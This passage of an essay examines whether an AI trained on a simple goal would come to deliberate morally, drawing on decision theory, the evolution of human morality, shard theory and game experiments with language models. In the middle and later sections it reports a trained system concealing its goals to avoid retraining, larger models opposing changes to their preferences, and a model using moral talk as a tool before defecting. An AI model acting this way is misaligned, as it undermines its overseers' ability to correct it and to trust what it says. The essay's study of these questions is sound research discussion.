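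A constrained maximiser therefore has part of what moral deliberation requires. It can reason about what would be fair and act on the answer even when this somewhat hinders its goal. But it chose the constraint for the sake of paperclips, so fairness influences it only within limits that it set without regard to fairness. Carlsmith suggests calling this cooperation and distinguishing it from morality. That seems right, although he also thinks such cooperation may help to prevent wars.

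### Cooperation without contact

Some decision theorists think that agents could cooperate even if they never met. The paperclip maximiser in the steel and coal example took the other agent's choice as given. But suppose the staple maximiser reasons in nearly the same way. *Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, and shipping the steel would be evidence that the coal is on its way. If the maximiser thinks the chance of receiving coal is 0.9 if it ships and 0.2 if it doesn't, the expected outputs are:

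EU(ship) = 0.9 × 200,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 180,000

EU(keep) = 0.2 × 300,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 140,000

So it ships, though this does not cause the other agent to ship. In 2017 the researcher Caspar Oesterheld extended this reasoning to the whole universe. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many distant agents who reason alike but have different values. Each could treat its own decision to help the others as evidence that they will help it, and all might do better by pursuing a compromise among their goals.

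Cooperation with distant agents might protect some people whom Gauthier leaves out. A paperclip maximiser could spare the humans near it because powerful agents far away care about creatures like us, and because sparing those humans is evidence that some of those agents are making paperclips. But it would need to accept a disputed theory of rational choice and to think that the distant agents' decisions are correlated with its own. It would also have to guess what they value, and nothing guarantees that kindness would have much weight in the compromise.

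Once an agent knows what the other has done, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the other's. Carlsmith describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which you move second and can see that I have already cooperated. An evidential reasoner would then cheat, while Gauthier's constrained maximiser would keep its word. Carlsmith also finds it strange that the rationality of decent behaviour should depend on anything as exotic as correlations with remote or hypothetical copies of oneself.

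### Turning universal means into ends

The pseudonymous blogger Roko made a more direct proposal in 2008, based on the convergence of instrumental goals. He suggested that an agent should from time to time adopt as final values whatever is useful for achieving nearly any goal. He called these *universal instrumental values* and gave creativity as one example. He thought they had a better claim to objectivity than human values or those of Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters, because they don't depend on the goal an agent starts with.

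Yudkowsky answered in *Invisible Frameworks* (2008) that no action is universally useful, since for any button there is a possible mind whose only goal is not to press it. One could still look for things that most minds would find useful, given some way of weighting the minds, but valuing those things for their own sake would defeat their purpose. Almost any agent has a use for travel, and driving is a good way to get to dinner parties or to buy chocolate, but that is no reason to drive around with no destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had picked creativity over driving because creativity already appealed to him. An agent that didn't already believe that wide usefulness makes something worth having for its own sake would also not be moved by the argument.

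A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to follow Roko's advice, because an agent that valued energy for its own sake would hoard energy it could have used to make paperclips. The advice wouldn't make it kinder either, because an agent that wanted survival, technology and resources for their own sake could still regard people as a supply of useful atoms.

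## How did selection for reproduction produce moral deliberation, and would AI training do the same?

Humans are the only known case in which a process with a simple criterion, reproduction, produced beings who deliberate about right and wrong. A gene spreads when it leaves more copies than rival genes do, and natural selection has no other criterion. If selection by that criterion was enough to produce people who go to prison for a principle, training an AI on an equally simple score might produce something similar.

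### From kin care to general principles

Yudkowsky traces how this could have happened in *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, a dialogue in which one speaker keeps asking how a cruel and mindless process could have made creatures that love. The other speaker begins with the fact that a mother's children share her genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton had expressed the general idea as a formula in 1964. A gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

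r × B > C

Here C is the number of expected offspring the helper loses by helping, B is the number the relative gains, and r measures how closely the two are related. The value of r is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If the helper loses one expected child and the relative gains three, the gene spreads when the relative is a full sister (1.5 > 1) but not when she is a first cousin (0.375 < 1).

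People also adopt children and love them for their own sake. Yudkowsky answers that organisms carry out the behaviours that evolution gave them and do not calculate their genetic fitness. Selection only had to produce a parent who becomes attached to a baby in her care, since for most of our past that baby was usually hers.

Friendship between unrelated people needs a different explanation. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed *reciprocal altruism*, in which helping a stranger benefits the helper because the stranger is likely to return the favour. He suggested that gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats evolved to regulate these exchanges. Yudkowsky adds that the most dangerous person in a tribe was sometimes the one with the most allies.

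But an exchange of favours can't explain why some people die for their friends, since the dead get nothing in return. Yudkowsky's explanation is that we try to tell true friends from fair-weather ones, and are devoted only to those we think are devoted to us. Someone with many true friends is much more formidable than someone with many fair-weather allies, so selection could favour real devotion even though it is sometimes fatal. This resembles Gauthier's case for constrained maximisers, except that the disposition comes from selection rather than the agent's own choice.

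Humans also argue about what their group should do. A man who says he should have the meat because he wants it won't persuade the others, so he has to show that his proposal suits them too. To take part in such arguments, people had to be able to consider the question "What should be done?" and respond to each other's answers.

The last factor Yudkowsky lists is a preference for simple moral principles, which he thinks people may have carried over from their preference for simple explanations of facts. "Don't hurt people" is simpler than "Don't hurt your brother, your friend or anyone who has shared food with you". Combined with empathy, a sense of fairness and duty, and a long history of ideas spreading from person to person, this preference can produce someone like Gandhi, who tried to serve people whether or not they served him. Reasoning can then change a person's final goals, which makes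 it moral deliberation in the full sense.

This last part of the story is also the most speculative. The questioner in the dialogue complains, with some justification, that it could explain any human behaviour. Hamilton's formula predicts that people will favour close relatives over distant ones. A taste for simplicity could have led to "Look after your own" as easily as to "Don't hurt people", and many societies have preferred the first.

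Philosophers who study the origins of morality give broadly similar accounts. According to *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024), Richard Joyce holds that our moral values come from an innate capacity that evolved to foster cooperation. Sharon Street holds that selection largely shaped our values, and that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped anyone reproduce. Both use these claims to challenge moral realism or moral knowledge, and those challenges are much more controversial than the claims themselves.

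*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a computer simulation in which language models play hunter-gatherers with various moral dispositions. The researchers varied how easily the characters recognised each other's moral type and how much they could communicate. Judging others had a downside, which affected which type did best in each setting, and there was a "self-purging effect" among selfish characters. This is weak evidence about prehistory, because the models had already learned from human writing how selfish people behave and what tends to happen to them. The characters also started with their dispositions, so the simulation tests which dispositions do well, not how selection could have created them.

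### Who had the simple goal

Natural selection had a simple criterion, reproduction, but the people it produced do not pursue it. Bostrom points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that someone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could support. In Yudkowsky's phrase, the criterion "shattered into a thousand values", such as friendship, beauty and justice, which people care about whether or not they lead to more children.

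A paperclip maximiser differs from humans because its simple criterion is its own utility function. A comparable human would have spreading her genes as her only final goal, and would give it up after thinking about ethics. Human evolution offers no example of this. People could become attached to adopted children and strangers because no mechanism in their brains overrode every attachment that failed to spread their genes.

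Natural selection may be the closest thing in nature to the maximiser, but it is not an agent and cannot reflect. After hundreds of millions of years of selection, elephants still starve when their last teeth wear out. Because selection cannot reflect, its failure to prevent such suffering doesn't tell us what a reflective maximiser would do.

The human case is more informative about an agent *trained* on a simple objective, since the agent might not end up with that objective as its goal.

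### Training objectives and learned goals

A *training objective* is the score a learning process uses to select or adjust a system. Suppose engineers train a neural network to run a factory and score it by how many paperclips the factory makes each day. The learning process makes many small changes to the network's internal numbers to raise the score. The network ends up with whatever mechanisms led to high scores, and these need not include a wish for paperclips.

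Suppose that every training factory turns all its wire into paperclips, and each paperclip passes a counter. One network might aim to make paperclips, another to use up wire, and a third to raise the number on the counter. All three would make 10,000 paperclips a day, so they would get the same score. In a factory that can also make staples, the second network might make those instead if they used up wire faster. The third might turn the counter's dial if it could reach it, and neither network would be making a mistake by the standard of its own goal.

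Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the usual terms for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), and used natural selection and humans as one illustration. A *mesa-optimiser* is a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one its designers used in training. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, adds that a mesa-optimiser with long-term goals would have a reason to conceal them, because its designers might retrain it if they knew.

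Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the same comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce equally unforeseen wants, with much worse results.

Training on a simple objective might therefore produce an agent without a simple goal. Such an agent could have moral motivation, but many other results are also possible.

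### Arbitrary substitutes

*Niceness is unnatural*, a forum post, argues against the hope that an AI raised among other agents would become kind, much as children do. Its author accepts that kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and win trust more easily, but argues that an agent could get the same benefits by keeping a long record of honesty, by making its thinking easy for others to inspect, or by merging completely with its allies.

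An agent that wins trust by adopting some of its partners' aims must still determine how much weight to give those aims, how long to be patient, and which kinds of cheating to watch for. Humans got their answers from their ancestors' surroundings and from the way their brains work. Different answers might produce something that we wouldn't recognise as kindness, or that failed in circumstances nobody expected. People know that power tends to corrupt humans and can guard against it, but they wouldn't know what corrupts an unfamiliar mind.

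Empathy may depend on how the human brain happens to be built. People perhaps use much the same machinery to imagine other people's minds as to represent their own, which would be efficient. Imagining someone else's pain could then easily cause pain. An AI might have nothing that closely corresponds to pain, and might predict people with machinery separate from whatever guides its own choices. The author offers this as a plausible example, not an established account of empathy.

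These are good reasons to doubt that similar pressures would produce kindness again by themselves. They are weaker reasons to doubt that engineers could train for kindness directly, because engineers don't need to repeat human evolution to imitate its results. However, engineers mostly train on behaviour, and an agent may behave kindly in training for any of several reasons.

### Learning within a lifetime

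The researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner are more hopeful. Their *shard theory* explains human values by what happens during a person's life. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone whose friend smiles at her. The smile activates her brain's reward centre, and her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit her friend or tell a joke, making her more likely to have them in similar situations. After many such events she has a friendship "shard", an influence on her decisions that becomes active when friends are involved. In this theory, her values consist of many such shards.

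The host of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, describes shard theory in a 2023 interview as focusing on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of posts, includes one titled "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI". Natural selection changes genes, which can only indirectly influence what a person comes to value, whereas training changes the network itself, as experience changes a child's brain. If childhood is the better comparison, the right rewards might lead a machine to become attached to people, as fairly simple rewards have done in billions of children.

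If shard theory is right, training is also less likely to produce a paperclip maximiser. A network rewarded for making paperclips might come to value several things that regularly accompanied its rewards, such as smoothly running machines or a pleased supervisor. These values could conflict, and the network might deliberate about which to follow. But it would have no particular reason to care about fairness unless it had been rewarded for decisions in which it considered fairness.

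The comparison with childhood also leaves out children's innate dispositions. A baby finds smiles rewarding because evolution made her that way, and the infants in Railton's account start out disposed to trust and cooperate. The people who train an AI have to supply whatever genes supply in a child. They can presumably omit some of it, such as our desire for revenge, but they would need to know which parts are essential.

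### Which conditions AI training shares

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* reports a common reply to pessimists. An AI's mind has to be small enough to exist, so it must divide its objectives into subgoals, and these may resemble ours. It is also surrounded by intelligent creatures that treat it according to whether they can understand and trust it. These pressures might produce fairness and honesty in machines as they did in people. Whether they would depends on how closely a machine's situation matches that of our ancestors:

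| Condition | How it favoured morality in humans | Whether AI training shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | People met again those they had cheated | Partly: training rewards the same habits many times, but often in separate episodes that the system doesn't remember |
| Rough equality of power | Nobody was strong enough to ignore everyone else | No: developers have most of the power during training, and a superintelligence might have most of it later |
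| Dependence | People needed each other for food, defence and childcare | Partly: the system needs people to run its hardware, but it need not earn their help as a child or neighbour must |
| Readable motives | Faces, gossip and long acquaintance made pretence difficult | Partly: developers can examine the system's behaviour and some of its internal workings |

The most important difference between human evolution and AI training may be that early humans were roughly equal in power. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that hunter-gatherers joined forces to control would-be tyrants, so even the strongest man had to consider what the others would tolerate. A superintelligence might learn good habits while people could still correct it and then become too powerful for them to restrain, which no early human ever was.

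On the other hand, AI training has an advantage over evolution because developers want a moral result. In this respect, it is more like dog breeding than natural selection. Sekatskaya describes two ways developers might pass on human morality. A system can absorb the moral habits implicit in human writing, and developers can then reward cooperative answers or train it to criticise its own answers using a list of principles.

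Sekatskaya also suggests that machines might develop similar norms independently, just as sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies. Any social species is likely to forbid killing within the group, because groups without such a rule tend to die out. But this rule would protect humans only if the machines counted them as members. Sekatskaya herself limits the prediction to agents for whom cooperation remains mutually beneficial.

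Even if the conditions of AI training closely matched those of human evolution, we would not know how reliably such conditions produce morality. Bostrom makes a similar point about intelligent life. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, any observers would still find themselves on a planet where it had survived, and might wrongly conclude that survival was almost inevitable. Likewise, only creatures that have a morality will wonder where it came from, so our own case shows that selection can produce moral beings but not how often it does.

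### Keeping a morality that came from training

A machine that acquired moral motives from training might later be able to remove them. Sekatskaya compares this to a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make us stop caring about babies. We would refuse it even for a reward, much as Gandhi refuses the pill in Arbital's example. She argues that a superintelligence might likewise keep its concern for humans, provided it regards that concern as its own rather than as a constraint someone imposed on it.

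An agent whose goals conflict can't preserve them all. *Niceness is unnatural* describes an AI that is kind when a smiling human is in front of its camera and indifferent to people it cannot see. If it notices the inconsistency, it may extend its kindness to everyone or abandon it. In Yudkowsky's story, a taste for simple principles helped turn concern for friends into concern for humanity. But "Be kind to nobody" is just as simple as "Be kind to everybody", so the AI's choice will depend on its other motives and on how it resolves conflicts.

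A machine's values could also change when it learns where they came from. Dale and Saad compare evolved values to a belief that you got from a pill. If you learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, your belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. A machine might reason the same way about values that came from evolution, and Dale and Saad warn that it could change them even if the argument is unsound. A paperclip maximiser would be less vulnerable, because it never supposed that its goal was true and could keep pursuing it after learning exactly how its utility function came about.

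### Whether selection ties intelligence to values

According to two arguments from 2026, selection connects intelligence and values more closely than the orthogonality thesis suggests. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel begins with an animal that eats a poisonous berry and dies. An animal that spits out bitter berries has an internal test that often rejects the poison before it can kill. Heylighen borrows the psychologist Donald Campbell's term for such tests, *vicarious selectors*, because they stand in for natural selection. Evolution gradually added many more, including thirst, pain and fear, and never combined them into a single score.

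Heylighen argues that an intelligent agent needs such tests to decide what deserves its attention. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player faces 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. He thinks an agent that judged everything by a single goal would not know which possibilities to consider. Language models avoid the problem by continuing a text much as people would, and so, in his view, they absorb people's values along with their knowledge. If someone asked for the most productive possible paperclip factory, a language model would not propose human flesh as a raw material, because that suggestion would be extremely implausible in human writing.

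But chess programs count against the general argument. Their only goal is to win, and they beat every human player without examining all possible sequences of moves. Some learn which positions tend to lead to victory and concentrate on those. A paperclip maximiser could similarly learn which plans tend to lead to paperclips. It would need many rules about what to notice, but all of them could serve the one goal.

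Heylighen's argument is stronger for language models, whose sense of what is relevant comes from people. He adds that users and developers select AI systems for usefulness, which should make them submissive rather than domineering. He also acknowledges that this selection encourages flattery and that chatbots have strengthened some users' delusions. So selecting a system to please people doesn't necessarily make it care what happens to them.

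*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that a superintelligence could understand morality without caring about it, and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. But it argues that such a goal would not last among agents that compete and improve themselves. Intelligence is useful in almost any situation, so selection should favour agents that value it for its own sake. Roko wanted agents to choose to turn universal means into ends, whereas in this argument competition selects the agents that do so. The author expects the winners to use their intelligence mainly to become more intelligent, and does not expect them to be kind.

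On this view, a simple goal puts a maximiser at a disadvantage. It must keep a clear idea of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changes, and must reject changes to itself that would make it more competitive but less devoted to paperclips. Even a small disadvantage would matter if competition never ended. Suppose maximisers and their rivals start with equal resources, and the maximisers' resources shrink by 1 per cent relative to their rivals' in each round. After 1,000 rounds, the maximisers have 0.99^1,000, or about 1/23,000, of what their rivals have. The 5 per cent handicap in Christiano's argument made little difference because he considered a single race.

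It is unclear whether the disadvantage would be nearly that large. A maximiser that foresaw a long contest could put off making paperclips and put everything into becoming more intelligent, as its rivals do. The author replies that this doesn't settle whether the maximiser's motives would survive long reflection and new discoveries. That is fair, but a definition of a paperclip is tiny compared with a model of the world, and the maximiser would have a strong reason to protect it.

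The post also uses human history as evidence that goals expand as intelligence grows. An urge to explore the next valley eventually led people to map the radiation left over from the early universe. But people began with many vague drives, which leave more room for reinterpretation than a goal defined by a precise count of paperclips. One commenter doubts that selection must favour intelligence, since ants are very successful and small programs that copied themselves quickly might outcompete clever ones.

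The author considers *lock-in* the strongest objection. A system with a foolish goal, such as making paperclips, might win once and then prevent any rival from arising. The author answers that staying in control would be very difficult and would require ever more intelligence. This may be true, but the system could want that intelligence only to protect its paperclips.

### What selection can take away

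Selection could also remove moral motives that already exist. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom criticises the "Panglossian" belief that evolution can be trusted to keep producing what we value. He imagines a future in which people have copied their minds onto computers, and competition leads these minds to hire specialised modules for arithmetic, language and eventually their personal decisions. Those who keep doing these tasks themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out. The result might be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious, but love, humour and play disappear because constant drudgery is more productive.

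Bostrom argues that we have no strong reason to rule out either outcome, though he does not predict them, because the activities we value helped our ancestors in conditions that may not last. He adds that art and play might not survive even as displays of ability, like a peacock's tail, because advanced agents might instead hire auditors to inspect each other's abilities directly. Devoted friendship may also be at risk. If it evolved partly because people had no better way to show they could be trusted, agents able to check each other's code might cooperate reliably without affection.

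Selection favours different traits depending on who or what does the selecting. Heylighen expects users to favour helpful systems, whereas *AI and Evolution* argues that the most successful AIs will be those that can deceive humans and seek power. Both could be right at different times. Users can reward helpfulness as long as they can recognise it and switch systems, but they have less influence once AIs compete mainly with each other for resources.

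Bostrom proposes changing the conditions for success. A government might, for instance, tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidise minds that keep the qualities we value. But a country that did this alone would fall behind less scrupulous rivals. He therefore concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in the long run. A paperclip maximiser that became a singleton would also escape competition, and could use its position to protect its own goal.

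## What do today's AI systems show?

The most direct experiment would be to train an agent on a simple objective, keep all human moral writing away from it until it could reason as well as a person, and see whether it began to care about right and wrong. Nobody has done this. Agents that learned only from a score are good at a narrow range of tasks, and the systems with broad abilities learned them largely from human writing.

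Each kind of system can still provide evidence on part of the question. An agent trained on a game score has a simple training objective and hasn't learned morality from people. But it usually has no concept of a promise or a person, so its failure to become moral is hardly surprising. A language model acquires moral competence by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of human writing. Because that competence comes from people, the model can't show whether morality would arise from a simple objective. Developers can, however, test what happens to the model's morality when they train it further on simple rewards, such as points for correct answers to maths problems. The model might keep acting on moral considerations, use them only when doing so increases its reward, or stop acting on them.

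### Agents trained on a score

Dung takes the success of reinforcement learning with almost any reward as evidence that skills and goals are already separate in today's AI systems. Even a large model capable of sophisticated processing can learn to maximise the score in a video game. To refute the thesis, he says, a critic must show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain skills.

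When Dung says that a system has a goal, he is describing a pattern in its behaviour, so he can apply the word to present systems without claiming that they have desires like ours. In this sense, the AI that went right instead of collecting the coin skilfully pursued a goal that nobody had chosen, which also supports the view that skill and goals are independent.

Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce broad ability, and game-playing agents don't settle the question. Companies built today's most broadly capable systems by training them on human text, then applying reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of their answers. If there is no other route to broad ability, a paperclip maximiser would also have to learn from human text first. It would then know a great deal about human values, but training it to make paperclips might remove any attachment to those values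 while leaving the knowledge intact. In a plain-language summary of his article, Dung calls the support from machine learning tentative.

In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues also put score-trained agents into a social dilemma, a simple game in which two agents gathered apples and each could briefly knock the other out of play. The agents learned to do so more often when apples were scarce. Unlike Danielson's programs, whose strategies he wrote himself, these agents learned theirs from the score. They had no moral concepts to apply, so the experiment shows what a simple reward favours, but not whether an agent that understood fairness would care about it.

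### Whether reasoning makes a model more cooperative

Li and Shirado (2025) found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that several models treated others worse when they had more time to think. One might expect the opposite if reflection led intelligent agents to morality. They first tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in a four-player public goods game. Each player has 100 points and can keep them or contribute them to a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. A contribution of 100 returns 50 points to each player, so contributing always leaves the contributor 50 points worse off. But everyone ends with 200 if all contribute and with 100 if nobody does.

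GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once. When Li and Shirado had it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33 per cent of trials. In a separate test, asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced its likelihood of cooperating by 57.7 per cent.

They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers have trained to work through a problem at length before answering. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the steel and coal example, with points in place of thousands of paperclips. Another was the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of 100 points to give to a partner who has none and can do nothing in return. Each figure comes from 100 trials:

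| Models, without and with reasoning | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in the public goods game | Average share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, then 16% | 96%, then 20% | 50%, then 42% |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96%, then 3% | 100%, then 2% | 47%, then 30% |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 3%, then 0% | 23%, then 0% | 49%, then 28% |
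| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100%, then 96% | 99%, then 93% | 41%, then 32% |

The fall is dramatic for OpenAI and Google. DeepSeek's ordinary model hardly cooperated to begin with, and Claude changed little.

"Greed" seems too strong a word for how the reasoning models played the dictator game. An agent that cared only about its own points would give nothing, because the partner can't reward or punish it. Reasoning made the models less generous, but they still gave away between 28 and 42 per cent on average.

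It is also unclear whether the models reasoned their way to selfishness or assumed it at the start. The instructions listed the points each choice would earn and left everything else uncertain, including which strategies were preferable. A model rewarded for solving problems may well treat this as a problem in game theory, where the textbook answer is to keep the points. In one trial, the last of GPT-4o's five steps was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Li and Shirado suggest, in what they more or less admit is a guess, that developers train models to give people cooperative answers, while some reasoning techniques trace back to research on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

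Li and Shirado also had groups of four agents play ten rounds without telling them how many there would be. Groups made up only of GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, and groups made up only of o1 averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from its contributions, but GPT-4o then contributed less and less. So o1's reasoning was not even a good way to earn points over ten rounds, at least when the rest of the group reasoned the same way. Gauthier would say that these agents needed a way to recognise each other and commit themselves to cooperating.

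These experiments bear on moral deliberation in the full sense, because they test whether thinking leads a model to give others' interests more weight. They are evidence against the idea that additional reasoning always has this effect. They can't show that the models lack moral competence, since a model might be able to identify what a generous person would do and still keep the points. Keeping one's own points in an anonymous game is also at most a minor wrong.

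### Models that could punish each other

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, they received 20 tokens and chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. The researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among its members. With all seven in one group, a contributor got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it gave (1.6 ÷ 7), although everyone would be better off if all contributed.

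| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices to contribute 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3. The first two models in the table are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models, so the overall pattern agrees with Li and Shirado's. But within o3-mini, where only the amount of reasoning changed, average contributions rose with more reasoning. At the high setting, many choices were very generous and many were very stingy. The results for that setting and for o1-preview each come from a single run because of the cost.

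The researchers asked each agent to justify its choices and had GPT-4o sort the justifications. Agents in increasingly cooperative groups were 63 percentage points more likely to give cooperative arguments than agents in groups where cooperation collapsed. These arguments aren't enough to establish moral motives, because an agent can also argue for cooperation out of self-interest. One of Llama's justifications for contributing everything was that this would raise the project's earnings and "by extension, my own payoff", and might lead others to reward it. The maximiser's appeal on behalf of its factory workers was similar. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against treating any of the behaviour as evidence of moral reasoning.

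### What happened with newer models

Later results cast doubt on the claim that reasoning generally makes models less cooperative. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Two of the models came in versions with and without explicit reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39 or 40 per cent of the time in both versions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it. These pairs are a fairer test of reasoning than a comparison of GPT-4o with o1, which also differ in other ways.

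de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared older ordinary models with newer reasoning ones in a prisoner's dilemma of 20 rounds. The models played against scripted partners, some generous and some exploitative. The older models cooperated in 43 to 57 per cent of rounds on average, and the newer ones in 52 to 57 per cent. The newer models were also discriminating. They cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with exploitative ones.

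The same researchers tried a *harmony game*, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does, so even a perfectly selfish agent should cooperate. The older models did so only about 60 per cent of the time, while the newer ones always did. Some of the older models' explanations suggest that they were trying to match their partner's behaviour without noticing that the payoffs had changed. Their cooperation in real dilemmas may therefore come partly from habit or confusion, and a reasoning model that cooperates less in those dilemmas hasn't necessarily lost a moral motive.

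Cooperation can also collapse without any explicit reasoning. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B played a prisoner's dilemma without written reasoning. It cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it remembered one past round and 25 per cent when it remembered 80. Three other models almost always cooperated, however much they remembered.

One of those three was Llama 3.3 70B, which had also contributed nearly everything in the game with sanctions. But Affonso found that it cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated, and 22 per cent after its partner had defected, a pattern that no sensible strategy explains. DeepSeek-V3 was also inconsistent, cooperating in only 3 of 100 trials of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma but never free-riding in Guzman Piedrahita's experiment. The games differ in their wording and rules, which evidently affect the models'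 behaviour a great deal. A person of settled character would presumably not change this much across them.

Affonso's comparison across developers is more informative about the orthogonality thesis. Models scored similarly on coordination and strategic depth, which measure skill at playing games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The developer was a better predictor of a model's cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative over several generations, falling from 50.3 per cent to 1.5 per cent, while Google's Flash models became more cooperative, rising from 8.3 per cent to 56.8 per cent.

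If intelligence by itself brought concern for others, models of similar strategic skill should not differ this widely, and stronger generations should not move in opposite directions. The results fit better with the view that developers' training choices determine how cooperative a model is. They don't prove this, because Affonso did not control how the companies trained their models. He also ran only one trial of each pairing for the most advanced models, so small differences between them mean little.

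### The last round

The last round of a repeated game is a better test of motive than the average over all rounds, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In de Melo and colleagues' game, a player whose partner cooperates in the last round earns 5 points by cooperating and 7 by defecting. A straightforward maximiser defects, while Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates.

With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if it had been told that its partner was cooperative. If it had been told the partner was uncooperative, it cooperated more when the partner's face showed joy at mutual cooperation than regret at a missed chance to exploit. All three models cooperated at about the same rate over the whole game, so the averages alone don't show these differences.

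Affonso found a similar split in games of ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round. Some of the fixed strategies it played against defected often, and it rarely cooperated with a partner that had just defected. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54 per cent through the ninth round, then fell to zero. Its written reasoning mentioned trust and reputation through the ninth round but turned to strategy and defection in the tenth, which suggests that it was using moral language as a tool.

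Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake. Their last-round behaviour is some evidence for this, and is the closest these experiments come to showing moral motivation. But he acknowledges that the models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the final round. A habit learned from examples would also produce the same choices as a concern for fairness. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to greatly increase what a model gives up by cooperating, or test it in a situation where the fair act looks nothing like the ones its training rewarded. In any case, none of these models started with a simple objective and arrived at fairness through reasoning.

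### Whether models have goals to revise

The arguments about goal preservation assumed an agent with a utility function, which language models may not have. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then looked for a utility function that would account for the answers.

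Their method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1.5, y has 0.5 and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. If no set of averages and variances predicts the answers well, the model's preferences don't fit together.

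The fit improved as models became larger. Large models also rarely had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A), which appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples for the largest models. When answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Preferences did not always improve as they became more coherent. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They say it might deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked outright. Larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences changed, which resembles goal preservation, although the researchers found no sign that present models act to prevent such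 changes. But larger models also tended to be more averse to gaining power by coercion.

Larger models' preferences also resembled each other more. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. If they are right, the resemblance gives little support to Cotton-Barratt's convergent morality thesis.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that the preferences are as coherent as they look. They point out that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices and harder to predict new ones. They took 100 of the statements, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers protecting a forest to some other outcome should keep that preference when the forest gets better protection.

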